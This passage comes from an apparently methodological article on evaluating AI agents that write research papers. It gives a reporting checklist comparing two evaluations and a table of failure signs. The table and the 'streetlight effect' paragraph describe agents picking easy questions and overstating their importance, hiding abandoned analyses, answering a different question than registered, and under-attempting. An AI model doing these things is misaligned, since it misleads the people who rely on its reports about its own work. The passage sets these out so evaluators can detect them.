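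The number of runs matters especially for self-chosen work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that one conference of AI-led papers accepted 48 of 315 submissions. Even that total excludes any papers that were discarded before submission.

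The last two columns show what Fujimura reports and what Zampa says APE reports. A dash means the source describes no equivalent.

| Item | What to report | Fujimura | APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Exact wording, budget, and what the system could see | Yes | In outline |
| Open choices | What the system decided, and the required elements | Yes | In outline |
| Runs | Number started, finished, failed and excluded | Yes | Yes, with failures released |
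| Questions | Every registered question and the rejected candidates | Yes | – |
| Difficulty | Rating, method, reference panel and standard error | – | Topic crowding only |
| Question answered | How often it differed from the registered one | – | – |
| Execution | Rubric, pass mark, judges, and what they saw in what order | Yes, without a pass mark | Criteria and judge |
| Style | Marks for original and reformatted papers | PDF and Markdown versions | – |
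| Free round | Passes, tasks, ability and standard error | Review scores only | Ratings with uncertainty |
| Assigned round | The same, on shared tasks | – | – |
| Choice effect | Estimate, interval and smallest detectable effect | – | – |
| Sensitivity | Results if difficulty, slope or judging is off | – | – |
| Changes | Every departure from the plan | Yes | – |

Fujimura's entry under "changes" includes a decision, made after three later results were known, to count the pilot run. Both evaluations are strongest on openness about their runs and weakest on the items that would separate difficulty from execution.

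### Signs of failure

Some failures are visible in the logs before anyone grades a paper. The two main agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own AI reviewers were still rejecting the papers. Du and Chung describe a *streetlight effect*, in which agents pursue easier questions and justify them as important. When Du and Chung asked whether a game-playing program makes internal plans, the comparison systems mostly found signs of planning in the program's internal activity, but recovered almost nothing about how the plans form or whether changing them changes the program's behaviour.

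| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The system picks easy questions | High pass rate at low rated difficulty, and a much lower one on assigned tasks |
| It tries several questions and submits the one that worked | Abandoned analyses in the logs that the paper doesn't list |
| It answers a different question | The reader's version differs from the registered question |
| It attempts too little | Unspent budget, and claims that shrink with each draft |
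| It stays under the streetlight | Findings cluster in the easiest part of the question |
| Judges reward style | Marks fall when an editor reformats the paper |
| Judges reward difficulty | The same planted fault costs fewer marks on a hard question |
| Difficulty ratings are wrong | New panel attempts give a different pass rate from the one the rating implies |
| Runs are missing | The report covers fewer runs than the system started |
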